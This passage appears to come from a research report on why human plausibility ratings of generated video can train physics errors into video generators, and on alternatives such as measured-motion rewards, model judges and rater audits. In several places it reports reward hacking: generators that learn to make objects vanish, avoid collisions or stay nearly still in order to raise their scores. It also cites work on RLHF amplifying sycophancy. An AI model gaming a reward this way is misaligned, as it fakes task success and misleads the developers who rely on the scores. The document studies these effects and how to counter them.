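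The success rates depend partly on how the video is converted to movement. When the researchers converted footage of correct demonstrations in the same way, the robot succeeded only 60% of the time, but this rose to 98% when they supplied the exact distance from the camera to each point in the scene. Many failures of generated clips may therefore come from errors in estimating depth, which plausibility ratings could not be expected to predict.

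*WorldArena 2.0* (2026) reports a weak association between world models' success in simulation and their success on a real robot, tested on pouring water and wiping a table. Even ratings that predict simulated success well would therefore need checking against real robots.

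## What happens when a model is trained on plausibility ratings

In a test, a wrong rating can at worst lead a developer to pick the weaker of two models, but in training it changes the clips the model generates. The standard training method can also turn a slight preference among raters into something the model does most of the time.

### From choices to a reward

The method, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), starts with pairs of clips made from the same prompt. Raters pick the more plausible clip in each pair. Developers then fit a reward model, which gives every clip *x* a score *r*(*x*), so that the scores reproduce the raters' choices as closely as possible:

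*P*(A over B) = σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)).

The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published this formula in 1952. It predicts an even split of votes when two clips have equal scores. It can also be rearranged to give the gap between two scores as the logarithm of the vote ratio, ln(votes for A / votes for B).

Next, developers adjust the generator to raise its average reward, with a penalty for moving away from the original model. Let *p*₀(*x*) be the probability that the original model generates clip *x*, and *p*(*x*) the probability after training. Training maximises

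average reward − *β* × average of ln(*p*(*x*)/*p*₀(*x*)),

where both averages are over the new model's clips and *β* sets the size of the penalty. At the maximum, no small shift of probability from one clip to another can help, so *r*(*x*) − *β* ln(*p*(*x*)/*p*₀(*x*)) must be the same for every clip. Rearranging gives

*p*(*x*) ∝ *p*₀(*x*) exp(*r*(*x*)/*β*).

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) showed that developers can train directly on the pairs, without a reward model, and still aim for the same optimum. Many video researchers use this method, called DPO.

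Under the formula, training multiplies the odds of any clip A against any clip B by exp((*r*(A) − *r*(B))/*β*). In terms of votes, this factor is (votes for A / votes for B)^(1/*β*). When *β* is small, the exponent is large, so even a narrow majority changes the odds a lot.

### How a small preference grows

Suppose a generator shows a ball on the correct path ten times as often as on a wrong one, and 60% of raters prefer the wrong path. The reward gap is ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.405. With *β* = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the wrong path by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. Those odds rise from 0.1 to about 5.8, so the generator now shows the wrong path about 85% of the time.

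The same calculation for other levels of preference, again with *β* = 0.1 and a wrong path that starts out in 9% of clips, gives:

| Raters who prefer the wrong path | Change in its odds | Clips with the wrong path after training |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | divided by 58 | 0.2% |
| 50% | none | 9% |
| 55% | multiplied by 7.4 | 43% |
| 60% | multiplied by 58 | 85% |
| 70% | multiplied by 4,800 | 99.8% |

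An error that raters miss belongs in the 50% row only if it is unrelated to anything else they care about. The reward gap is then zero, and training leaves the error as common as before. If the clips with the wrong path also happen to be sharper, raters will choose them for their sharpness, and training will make the wrong path more common.

An error can persist after training even when raters detect it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, points out that an output with zero probability in the original model still has zero probability after training. If a generator never produces a clip of an object falling at the right rate, raters have no correct clip to choose, and the developer has to supply correct footage another way.

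### Why more raters do not help

Adding raters makes a majority vote less accurate when each rater is more likely to pick the wrong clip. If raters judge independently and each has a 40% chance of picking the correct clip, the majority is right 35% of the time with three raters, about 15% with 25, and about 2% with 101. Voting does help when raters are usually right, so if each is right 60% of the time, the majority of 25 raters is right 85% of the time.

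Majority voting can also make training worse. A reward model fitted to individual votes learns the 60–40 split. If the developer instead records only the majority vote of three raters on each pair, the wrong path wins 65% of the pairs and the reward gap grows from 0.405 to 0.61. At *β* = 0.1, the generator would then show the wrong path 98% of the time.

These figures are for votes drawn independently from the population. If the same three people rate every pair and each has a fixed preference, their majority will be always right or always wrong, depending on which three people were chosen.

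### What the example leaves out

The example assumes that the reward model has learned the raters' preferences exactly, that the clips differ only in the ball's path, and that training reaches the optimum. Real training may stop well before the optimum, which would make the shift smaller. The shift also depends heavily on *β*. At *β* = 0.5, the same 60% preference would raise the wrong path's share only from 9% to 18%. A value of *β* cannot be carried over from one system to another because, as *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes, multiplying all the rewards by a constant has the same effect as dividing *β* by that constant.

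Paired clips of generated video usually differ in many ways, which could weaken the preference for the wrong path. If the path affects raters' choices in only one pair in five, and raters choose each path equally often in the rest, the overall preference for the wrong path is 52%. At *β* = 0.1, this multiplies the odds of the wrong path by 2.2 and raises its share to 18%.

A few exceptional clips could even reverse the result. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), which analyses why training makes language models flatter their users, shows that whether a trait spreads depends on the average of the exponential of its reward, rather than on its average reward. The best-scoring outputs heavily influence that exponential average. Suppose every clip with the wrong path scores 0.405, while 99% of the correct clips score 0 and the other 1% score 1. At *β* = 0.1, the wrong path's share would fall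 to about 2.5%, because training would favour the rare excellent clips. At *β* = 0.5, it would still rise, to about 17%.

Reward models also become less accurate as training goes on. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) explains that the model being trained can drift towards outputs unlike those the reward model was trained on, and that further training then amplifies the reward model's errors.

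The formulas therefore give the direction of the risk more reliably than its size. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) follows a shift shared by all raters through the same steps and finds that it can affect the final model's odds. It also says that nobody has yet measured the size of this effect in real systems.

### Evaluators trained on ratings

Several groups have trained models called evaluators to predict people's physics ratings. In *VIDEOPHY*, Bansal, Lin and colleagues (2025) hired 14 online workers who had studied physics in high school to answer yes or no to whether clips from twelve generators followed the laws of physics. In the test set, three workers judged each clip and the majority decided. Clips from the best generator, CogVideoX-5B, passed 53% of the time.

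The workers agreed with one another on 70% of these judgments, only 13 percentage points more than expected by chance. The twelve generators had an average pass rate of about 31%, and two people who each said yes at random 31% of the time would agree on 57% of clips.

VideoCon-Physics is an evaluator trained on about 6,000 physics judgments, with only one worker judging each clip. Given one clip that people had judged physically plausible and one they had judged implausible, it scored the plausible clip higher 73% of the time, up from 54% before this training. A version trained without clips from three of the video generators reached 72% on clips from those three.

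In *VideoPhy-2*, a larger study, Bansal, Peng and colleagues (2025) switched to a five-point scale and hid the prompt from the twelve workers who rated the physics, so that a clip wouldn't lose points for showing the wrong event. They trained a new evaluator on about 50,000 annotations of prompt-matching, overall physics and specific physical rules. On new prompts, its physics scores correlated with people's at 0.37, compared with 0.11 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. A correlation of 0.37 accounts for only about 14% of the variation in the ratings, so a generator trained against this evaluator could raise its score a lot without looking any better to people.

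When NVIDIA and its academic partners introduced their own evaluator, *PhyProbe*, they argued that raters judge each clip against the quality they are used to, so the meaning of a score of 4 may change as generators improve. They also argued that physical errors tend to appear alongside other visual faults, and that raters respond to the overall quality of the picture.

The evidence for drift is indirect. VideoPhy-2's evaluator had a rank correlation of 0.36 with VideoPhy-2's ratings but only 0.24 with those in another dataset, VideoFeedback2. Another evaluator, VideoScore2, had a correlation of 0.46 with VideoFeedback2's ratings but only 0.20 with VideoPhy-2's. Drift could cause these gaps, but so could differences in the raters, the questions or the generators. Measuring drift directly would mean asking new raters to score old clips.

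The claim about picture quality has better support, though the results are mixed. PhyProbe was trained on data about physical consistency, yet it predicted people's choices on MonetBench, a test of general video preferences, more often than VisionReward, a model built for that purpose (72.7% against 68.2%). In the first VideoPhy study, clips with better picture quality also tended to get better physics ratings. In VideoPhy-2, however, physics ratings correlated only weakly (0.09) with an automatic aesthetics score. This weak correlation doesn't rule out an effect of visual faults, because an attractive frame can still contain a melting hand. Separating the effects of physics and picture quality would require clips that vary in physics but not in quality, and PhyProbe's developers know of no such set with reliable human ratings.

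To reduce drift, PhyProbe was trained on pairwise comparisons, scores and fixed reference points (0 for real footage, 1 for obviously broken clips). It ranked real clips above generated ones at least 98% of the time on two tests. On pairs of generated clips, the comparison that matters for training a generator, its accuracy was 66% on VideoPhy-2 and 75% on VideoFeedback2.

Results for other evaluators are similar. The reward model in *WorldPhy* (2026), built for robot clips, predicted people's preferences in 39 of 50 pairs from generators covered in its training data and 38 of 50 from other generators. With so few pairs, its true accuracy on unfamiliar generators could be from about 63% to 86%. *PhyRubric* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to an evaluator already trained on ratings and found no improvement.

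An evaluator that predicts human judgments more accurately would make fewer random mistakes, but it would still favor the physical errors that people prefer. If most people choose a pendulum that swings too slowly over a correct one, an evaluator that predicts their choices perfectly will also score the slow pendulum higher.

### Generators trained on preferences

There is good evidence that training on preferences makes clips more appealing, but much less evidence that it makes their motion more accurate. *Step-Video-T2V Technical Report* (2025) reports a test in which three annotators compared clips from a generator trained on human feedback with clips from the original model on 300 prompts. The trained model scored 55% and the original 45%, with ties counted as half. This comparison doesn't measure physical accuracy, because it used the same kind of human judgment as the training.

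Using an evaluator in training creates the same problem. *PhyGDPO* (2025) trains a generator with VideoCon-Physics as part of the reward, and *PhyDetEx* (2025) uses a model judge to choose 2,500 pairs from a generator's own clips. If a developer then tests the generator with the same evaluator, a higher score may only mean the generator has learned the evaluator's quirks.

Bansal, Lin and colleagues also fine-tuned a generator on the VideoPhy data. The physical plausibility of its clips did not change, and the clips matched their prompts significantly less well. The researchers suggested that they had too little data and that the training was difficult to get right.

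Training a model to prefer the more physically plausible clip can also reward it for showing the wrong event. *When Physical Preferences Meet Semantic Constraints* (2026) reports that in over half of preference pairs, the clip with the better physics does not properly match the prompt. For example, if the prompt asks for a glass breaking, a clip of a glass standing still could get the higher plausibility rating.

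In *PhysMaster*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025) used both measured and human preferences, but for different scenes. For falling objects, they simulated the correct motion and automatically preferred whichever generated clip was closer to it. Ordinary training on simulated clips had already halved the error in the object's position, from 0.107 to 0.053 on their scale. Training on the automatic preferences, which involved no human raters, reduced it further, to 0.047.

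For everyday scenes, Ji and colleagues used 500 human-labelled examples. The generator's physics score on VideoPhy rose from 0.29 to 0.33 after ordinary training and to 0.40 after preference training. In a user study comparing these three versions, people chose the preference-trained version 67% of the time for rigid objects and 71% for fluids. The gains are large, but both measures depend on human ratings, so they don't show whether objects fell, slid or collided more accurately.

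### Whether a generator has learned a preferred error

No published experiment appears to have shown a generator learning a wrong law of motion because raters preferred it. This remains a prediction based on the training formula and on the wrong motions people prefer in simple animations.

In the closest result, training a video generator on human preferences made its clips look better and match their prompts more closely, but also reduced their motion. *DenseDPO* (Wu, Kag and colleagues, 2025) generated two five-second clips for each of 30,000 prompts, asked people which they preferred, and trained the generator on about 10,000 of these choices. Generators make fewer visible mistakes when little is moving, so people often chose a nearly still clip without obvious errors over one with more motion but distorted limbs. An automatic measure of motion fell from 84.9 to 72.6 on prompts about human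 action, but only from 83.3 to 80.3 on a second set of prompts.

In this experiment, a generator learned a bias from human choices, and a measure other than the ratings revealed it. But a nearly still clip often breaks no physical law, and raters probably chose such clips for their clean picture rather than their lack of motion. The experiment is therefore good evidence that training can pass on a side effect of raters' preferences, but only indirect evidence that it would pass on a physical error, such as a pendulum that swings too slowly.

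Wu and colleagues fixed the problem by changing how the pairs were made. They added noise to a real video and had the generator restore it twice, which produced two clips with similar motion but different details, so raters could no longer favour the stiller one. Raters also judged each second separately, because in over 60% of pairs each clip was better at some moments. With both changes, the measure of motion stayed at 84.7, and the researchers needed only a third as many labelled pairs.

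Another experiment tested random mistakes by reversing some of the labels. Reversing 20% did little damage, while reversing 40% lowered the visual quality score from 0.376 to 0.250. Doubling the number of correct labels raised the score to 0.395. So more labels help when raters make scattered mistakes, but the loss of motion came from a preference that raters shared.

*Diffusion-APO* (2026) takes another approach to the same bias. It collected 72,000 human-labelled pairs, then added 10,000 in which one clip was an artificially slowed version of normal video, to make the ranking model sensitive to the rhythm of motion. Slowing a clip also makes gravity look weaker, so pairs like these might train a reward model to penalise slow falls.

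Pendulums would test the prediction directly. A researcher could have a generator produce both correct and slightly slow swings, ask people which look more plausible, train the generator on their choices, and then compare the periods of its new swings with 2π√(*L*/*g*). If the swings became slower after training, the generator would have learned an error that people prefer.

### Training on measured motion

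Some researchers avoid the problem by computing the reward from the motion itself. Le, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *What about gravity in video generation?*, argue that neither people nor model judges can tell precisely how well a clip follows physical laws, except when it breaks them badly. They trained a generator on simulated falls, throws and slides, all of which have constant acceleration. An object with constant acceleration changes velocity by the same amount from each frame to the next, so

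*v*(*t*+1) − 2*v*(*t*) + *v*(*t*−1) = 0.

A separate program estimated the velocities from the movement of pixels, and the generator lost reward when the left-hand side of the equation differed from zero. This stage reduced the model's errors by 12.4% in position, 5.9% in velocity and 8.5% in acceleration. The model also improved on throws and slopes outside the range it had trained on.

Any constant acceleration satisfies the equation. A ball falling at 4.9 m/s² satisfies it as well as one falling at the correct 9.8 m/s², and so does an empty scene in which nothing moves. When Le and colleagues used this reward alone, the generator learned to make objects vanish. They prevented this with a second reward for matching the appearance of a simulated clip. Without the second reward, the measured error in acceleration fell further, by 23.8%, so a developer who looked only at that number would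 have missed the problem.

In *PhysRVG*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2026) gave a video generator a higher reward the closer each object's path was to its path in real footage of collisions, pendulums, falls and rolling. At first, the generator learned to show simple straight motion and avoid collisions, so the researchers gave extra weight to errors near the moment of impact. The final model's average error was 15 pixels, compared with 103 for Kling 2.5, the next best.

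This comparison favours the new model, which saw five frames of the real clip, while Kling saw only one and had to guess how fast things were already moving. Magi-1, which also continues video, had an error of 113. The models differed much less on the VideoPhy-2 physics score, which is based on ratings. Zhang, Gong and colleagues reported 0.44 for their model, 0.41 for Kling and 0.38 for Magi-1. Kling's plausibility score was nearly the same as the new model's, even though its path error was almost seven times as large. Some of Kling's paths may have been physically possible alternatives to the filmed ones, but a developer relying on the plausibility score would have had little reason to prefer the more accurate model.

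Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) report the strongest recent results in *Aligning Physical Reasoning and Video Generation via Coupled Reinforcement Learning*. They used the smaller version of NVIDIA's Cosmos 3, in which one part reasons about the scene and rewrites the prompt and another generates the video. They trained both parts together, rewarding videos that matched real footage in where and when things moved and how tracked points came together. The model's score on a revised version of Physics-IQ, which compares generated clips with filmed ones, rose from 34.8 to 48.3.

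That gain is partly built in, because the reward includes the benchmark's own measures. Two other results are stronger evidence. The video model's score from a model judge that was not used in training rose from 31.7 to 61.4. The researchers also used the video model, without changing it further, to help plan a robot's actions, and average success on two tasks rose from 14.0% to 41.5%. Some of this improvement may come from the earlier, ordinary training on physical and robot videos, which alone had raised the judge's score to 42.3.

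Besides checking against footage, another way to do without raters is to use a second model trained to predict video. *Inference-time Physics Alignment of Video Generative Models with Latent World Models* (2026) leaves the generator unchanged and scores its candidate clips by how poorly the second model predicts them. It reports that this worked better than asking a model judge. But when *PhyProbe* tested a score of this kind on pairs of clips from several datasets, the score picked the more physically consistent clip only 47% of the time, no better than guessing. Choosing among one generator's attempts at the same scene may be easier than comparing unrelated clips.

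Measured rewards cover fewer kinds of scene than human ratings, because a developer needs real footage, a simulation or an equation for each kind, while a person can judge almost anything. *RDPO* (2025) avoids some of this work by building preference pairs from ordinary real videos and the generator's own output, without human labels.

Comparing generated clips with real footage can also penalize plausible clips when a scene has a hidden property. A generated box that slides less far than the filmed one loses reward, even if the picture doesn't show how rough the floor is and both distances are possible. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their reward. A human rater would correctly accept both clips.

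## Whether training, tools and better questions improve the ratings

Measured rewards work only for scenes where a developer has footage, a simulation or an equation, so developers still need human ratings for other scenes. Training the raters, changing how they watch the clips, asking them narrower questions or giving them measurements might make those ratings more accurate. Researchers have used several of these methods but have rarely compared ratings made with and without them.

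### Physics courses, games and sport

Physics courses reduce the number of impetus answers people give on paper but do not eliminate them. Courses would probably improve ratings even less. Most adults already reject the curved path when they see the ball move, so a course has little left to correct. Viewers do make large errors about rolling wheels, but physics teachers' immediate impressions of them were no better than their students'. A course teaches people to work out an answer, which raters seldom have time to do.

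Practice with moving objects has not helped much either. Michael Masson and colleagues found in 2011 that video games improve people's predictions slightly. Ball sports made no difference in Hecht and Bertamini's sample. Their British students, most of them on a sports studies course, were only a little less likely than the American undergraduates to say a thrown ball speeds up after leaving the hand, and that gap could easily be due to chance.

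Training raters on the task itself is more promising but largely untested. A developer could show them clips with known errors and tell them after each answer whether they were right. This might teach them how fast a foam cup should fall, which they are unlikely to learn from a mechanics course or from playing football.

### Slow motion, replay and reference clips

Zhang and colleagues gave their expert annotators slow-motion playback, which helps with brief events but makes falls harder to judge, because even a correct fall looks too slow at half speed. Raters should therefore judge speed at normal playback first and use slow motion only to check contacts and shapes.

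Raters could also use a speed control as a crude measuring tool, adjusting a clip until its motion looks natural. If objects in the clip fall at 4.8 m/s², the correct setting is √(9.8/4.8), or about 1.4 times normal speed. One person's setting would mean little, because viewers in Kobayashi and Motoyoshi's study accepted anything from half to double speed for most scenes. The average of many settings might be informative if the developer compared it with the average for correct clips of the same kind, which would cancel out any general preference for slow or fast motion. People judged rolling balls fairly well in a furnished virtual room when they could make repeated adjustments, but nobody seems to have tried this with generated video.

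Another aid is a reference clip of the correct motion. If two balls start falling together, one under normal gravity and the other under half gravity, the second will have fallen only 50 cm when the first has fallen a metre. A rater who sees both doesn't need to remember how fast things fall.

In *PhysInOne*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of 153,810 simulated scenes and trained three video generators on part of it. Thirty-four people then ranked 801 generated clips after seeing the simulated reference for each scene. The researchers also computed a motion score, which compares how much energy the generated and reference videos contain at each frequency.

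| Generator | Motion score | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| SVD, original | 2.75 | 6.09 |
| SVD, fully fine-tuned | 3.15 | 6.08 |
| CogVideoX, original | 2.88 | 2.98 |
| Wan 2.2, original | 2.04 | 2.26 |
| Wan 2.2, fully fine-tuned | 2.98 | 5.95 |

Across all ten versions Zhou and colleagues tested, the correlation between their motion score and human ratings is about 0.49, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.20 to 0.86, though they described the correlation as high. Wan 2.2 improved on both measures after training, while SVD's motion score rose but its human rating stayed the same. The original CogVideoX had a slightly better motion score than the original SVD but a much lower human rating.

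Raters may have been responding to how the clips looked as well as to the motion, even though they could see the reference. The motion score could also be at fault, since matching the frequencies in a video is only an indirect test of its physics. No second group ranked the same clips without seeing the reference, so it is impossible to say how much the reference helped.

Reference clips have the same weakness as rewards based on real footage, because when a scene has a hidden property, a clip can differ from the reference and still be possible. Raters would need instructions to accept such differences, and would then have to decide which ones the starting picture allows.

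### One rating, a ranking or separate questions

A strict ranking forces raters to choose even when two clips look equally good or bad. The ten average ratings in the PhysInOne study have a mean of 4.5, the mean they would have if each clip got one point for each of the nine other clips ranked below it. Such scores can show that one generator ranked above another, but they could stay the same even if every generator improved.

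Separate questions should make a rating easier to interpret. *PhyMetric* (Meng, Cai and colleagues, 2026) has eight yes/no questions for each of 1,115 scenes. For a knife cutting a tomato, the questions include whether the knife touches the tomato and whether the tomato separates afterwards. A physically correct video should produce four yes answers and four no answers, so a rater who says yes to everything scores 50%.

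Meng and colleagues reported that these questions were essential for model judges. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 73.9% with the specific questions to 49.3% when they replaced each one with a general question about whether the video simulated the physics correctly. Most of this drop results from the scoring method, because a judge that repeats one verdict on the whole clip for all eight questions will match four of the eight answers, however good the verdict is.

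"Accuracy" is also a misleading name for this score, because the answer key describes a correct video rather than the generated one. If the knife passes through the tomato and leaves it whole, a judge loses a point for truthfully reporting this, but would gain one by ignoring the video and working out what should happen.

Agreement with people is a fairer test, and it is unclear whether specific questions improve it. Fifty people with graduate-level education or higher answered the specific questions for 100 of the scenes. Without an added description of the expected physics, GPT-5.4's scores correlated with theirs at 0.22 using the specific questions and 0.12 using the general one. For another judge, Qwen3.5-9B, the general question did slightly better (0.19 against 0.17). Differences this small could be due to chance, and no combination in the study exceeded 0.29.

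The study does not compare the two formats for human raters, because people answered only the specific questions. The questions also appeared beside a few still frames, and watching the full video was optional, which could have made people worse at judging motion.

Yes/no questions also tend to miss errors of degree, such as weak gravity. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that the format oversimplifies outcomes that can be partly correct, and suggest adding graded answers and continuous measurements.

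Milkey and colleagues required anyone who gave a robot clip less than full marks for plausibility to describe the violation and choose at least one of eight labels for it. This gives a developer something to check, but it might also discourage honest low scores. Hecht and Bertamini's students found it easy to rate a throw but struggled to mark the part that looked strange. A rater with the same difficulty might give full marks to avoid explaining. An "I can't say what is wrong" option would remove that incentive.

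### Tired and careless raters

Even a good question produces poor data if raters stop paying attention. Lin, Akbari and colleagues (2026) designed the *PhyGround* study to limit fatigue and careless answers. They recruited 459 people, mostly without specialist physics training, to rate 2,000 clips from eight video generators. Each person rated about 13 clips on average, whereas each annotator for VideoPhy-2 labelled about 1,700.

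Participants used desktop computers so that they saw the clips under similar conditions. They first studied three worked examples, including a water balloon hitting a cardboard target. The researchers hid the generators' names, assigned clips at random and shuffled their order for each person. Participants had to watch each clip at least once, then score it from 1 to 5 on three general questions and on two to four physical laws that applied to the scene.

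Afterwards, Lin and colleagues looked for four signs of careless work:

- nearly the same score for everything
- identical scores on every question within each clip
- scores far from other people's, by more than 1.8 points on average
- very little time on the page, or no record of playing the video

The researchers removed 107 people, 23% of the total, but did not remove anyone solely for disagreeing with others. This is sensible because a rater who notices an error that everyone else misses will also disagree with them.

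The remaining ratings gave stable rankings of the eight generators on physics. When the researchers split the 352 people left into two random halves, the halves' rankings had an average correlation of 0.91. Agreement on individual clips was less impressive. When two people rated clips made from the same prompt and neither called them equal, they agreed on the better one 73% of the time. Lin and colleagues report 70% and 75–80% for two earlier benchmarks, so the extra precautions did not produce unusually high agreement.

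Removing careless raters changed the generators' scores by about 0.06 points on the five-point scale, roughly twice as much as removing a similar number of people at random. By comparison, the gap between the best and worst generators was 0.72 points. Cutting the pool to 20 random people changed the scores by about 0.20 points. But 20 people rating 13 clips each provide only about 32 ratings per generator, so much of that change comes from having fewer ratings rather than fewer people.

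These results are reassuring about fatigue but do not measure it. People spent longest on the clips they disagreed about most, which suggests that they weren't rushing through the hard ones. Measuring fatigue would require comparing how well people judge the same clips early and late in a session. The study also had no group without the precautions, so it can't show how much each one helped.

More importantly, Lin and colleagues checked whether raters agreed with one another, not whether they caught known errors in clips, so their results would not reveal whether most raters shared a preference for wrong physics.

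People may also find physics harder to rate consistently than other qualities. In a pilot for *Physics Question Scene Graph*, six students rated 50 videos for objects, action, physics and overall quality, and agreed least about physics. Their answers were noisier when a clip broke physical laws. Lin and colleagues found almost no gap, with agreement of 74.5% for the physics scores and 76.0% for the general ones.

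### Measurements beside the clip

A rater who can't see that a ball is falling too slowly could still read its acceleration from a display. Suppose a tracking program records how far the ball has fallen at intervals of 0.125 seconds and finds 3.75 cm, 15 cm and 33.75 cm. In the second interval it fell 11.25 cm, and in the third 18.75 cm, an increase of 7.5 cm. Dividing by the square of the interval gives

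*a* = 0.075 / 0.125² = 4.8 m/s².

In practice the program should fit a single curve to the object's position in every frame, because an error of about 1 cm in each of the three positions could easily make the calculation above wrong by 1.6 m/s².

The program also needs the scale of the scene. If it classifies a 22 cm football as a 6.7 cm tennis ball, its estimate of every acceleration will be about 3.3 times too small. It can't correct this error if the scene shows only a ball in front of a blank wall.

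Other checks work without a known scale. An object falling from rest under constant acceleration covers distances in the ratio 1:3:5 in successive equal time intervals. A ball dropped onto a hard floor should never bounce higher than its starting point. These checks can reveal acceleration that changes during a fall or a bounce that adds energy, but not weak gravity.

An energy plot would be particularly useful for errors that viewers prefer. In one of Hecht and Bertamini's animations, the ball's horizontal speed rose from 8.1 to 14.6 m/s after the ball left the hand. This added ½(14.6² − 8.1²), or about 74 joules, of kinetic energy per kilogram, as much as the ball would gain by falling 7.5 metres. Some viewers found such throws natural, but a plot of the ball's total energy would show a sudden rise with nothing in the scene to cause it.

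No published study appears to have tested whether displays like these improve plausibility ratings. Meng and colleagues list object tracks only as a future addition to their benchmark. A simple experiment would give half the raters the display and the other half the clip alone, then compare how often each group flags errors of known size.

The experiment should include some wrong measurements too. In the virtual-room study, the starting tilt of the slope influenced people's answers, and a number on the screen might influence raters in the same way. Raters who accept the number without question add nothing to the program's result. They would be useful if they noticed that the program had followed a shadow instead of the ball, or had misjudged the size of the room.

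### Recent model judges

*PhysVista* (Peng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested model judges, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, on real and generated clips. The judges scored clips from 1 to 5, picked the more plausible of two clips, and marked when a violation happened. They also answered questions about uncertainty, such as whether a clip shows enough to determine a surface's friction.

| Result | GPT-5.2 | GPT-6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
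|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with reference scores | 0.33 | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| Correct choice between two clips | 51% | 54% | 38% | 57% |
| Overlap with the time people marked | 42% | 53% | 47% | 55% |
| Correct on uncertainty questions | 76% | 60% | 47% | 57% |

The newer models were clearly better at scoring clips and locating errors. But GPT-6 Sol did worse than GPT-5.2 on the uncertainty questions, so a model that judges visible errors better is not necessarily better at recognising a hidden property.

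The comparison scores were low, and no model in the study exceeded 59%. When both clips in a pair were real, the right answer was that they were equally plausible, but models tended to pick one anyway. They did best when one clip was real and the other generated, and much worse when both were generated, which is the comparison a developer needs for training.

Some models gave almost every clip the same score. Kimi K2.5 mostly gave the top score and Gemini 3.1 Pro the bottom one. Peng and colleagues gave every real clip a reference score of 5, so a judge that always answers 5 matches the reference on all the real clips without assessing their physics.

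The study can't show whether model judges find errors that people miss. The reference scores for generated clips are human ratings, so a judge that correctly flagged an error the raters had missed would score worse. The same limit applies to PhyJudge-9B, which Lin and colleagues trained on their participants' ratings. Its average scores differed from people's by 3.3%, compared with 16.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but matching human averages more closely doesn't help where people are wrong.

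One of Lin and colleagues' examples may be such a case. The prompt described a steel ball rolling into another, "both ceasing motion". People gave the collision in the generated clip 4.7 out of 5, and PhyJudge-9B gave it 5. Gemini gave it 1, and its stated reasons were that the collision violated conservation of momentum and included an unrealistic transformation. Lin and colleagues counted Gemini's score as a mistake.

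If both balls stopped on impact, Gemini was right about momentum. Two steel balls touch for less than a thousandth of a second. With a friction coefficient of 0.3, the floor could slow a ball by only about 0.003 m/s in that time, so the second ball should roll away. Raters may have accepted the clip partly because it matched the prompt. Lin and colleagues added expected outcomes to many of their prompts so that raters would notice missing events, but a wrong expected outcome can mislead them.

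However, Gemini was not generally more perceptive than people. In another example, people gave a frisbee's motion the lowest score for gravity and Gemini gave it the highest. The researchers chose these examples to illustrate disagreements between Gemini and people, so they can't be used to estimate how often either kind of mistake occurs.

Narrower questions sometimes bring an automated judge's ratings closer to people's. When Lin and colleagues added a checklist to Gemini's instructions, its average score for fluids rose from 1.86 to 3.29, against a human average of 3.57. The checklist did not help every automated judge, and the human raters never saw it, because the researchers feared it would make their scoring burdensome and mechanical. A developer would need to test both people and the automated judge on clips with known errors to find out whether the judge detects errors that people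 miss.

### An audit with known errors

A developer can run that test by planting errors in a batch of clips. Simulated scenes are convenient because the developer can render each one twice, once correctly and once with a single quantity changed. Raters then see both kinds of clip mixed in with their normal work, without knowing which are which.

Suppose raters give 200 yes/no answers on faulty clips of each type and 200 on the matching correct clips. These figures are invented:

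| Planted error | Faulty clips flagged | Correct clips flagged | *J* (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball passes through a shelf | 94% | 6% | 88 ± 5 |
| Hammer falls under half gravity | 60% | 15% | 45 ± 8 |
| Foam cup falls under half gravity | 18% | 16% | 2 ± 7 |
| Thrown ball speeds up after release | 20% | 30% | −10 ± 8 |

The margins are 95% intervals and assume independent answers. They would be wider if a few people supplied most of the answers.

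If the developer set a pass mark of 60 points in advance, single ratings pass only for the ball and the shelf. A majority vote of five independent raters would flag 68% of the faulty hammer clips and 3% of the correct ones, raising *J* to about 66, which would pass. Panels of five would not help with the foam cup, where *J* would still be about 1. For the thrown ball, *J* is below zero because raters prefer the error, so the developer should keep their ratings of such throws out of training and measure the ball's speed instead.

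The share of flagged clips that contain an error also depends on how common the error is. If 5% of a generator's hammer clips have half gravity, only about 17% of the clips that a single rater flags will have that error. With a panel of five, the share rises to about 57%. A developer who plans to discard every flagged clip should calculate this share first, because most of the discarded clips can be good even when *J* is respectable.

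The audit should include several sizes of each error. Raters might reliably notice when a hammer falls at half of normal gravity but not at 80%, in which case the developer can rely on them only for the larger error. Testing four types of error at four sizes, with 200 answers for each combination and 800 more on correct clips, would require 4,000 answers, fewer than the 5,796 clip ratings that Lin and colleagues collected. If each person rated 13 clips, the audit would need about 310 people.

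It should also include pairs in which both clips are possible, such as a crate sliding one metre in one clip and two metres in the other, on a floor of unknown roughness. Raters should accept both. If they consistently flag the longer slide, their ratings would train the generator to favour higher friction, even though the clips don't show how rough the floor is.

Planted errors are cleaner than the ones generators make, and raters may do worse when a clip with a wrong fall also has a flickering background and a distorted hand. The developer can reduce this difference by using the generator's own clips wherever a tracking program can measure the motion. A pass applies only to the raters, instructions and kinds of scene in the audit, so the developer should repeat the audit after changing any of them or moving to a new generator. The developer can also test model judges on the same clips to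 see whether they detect the slow foam cup that people miss.
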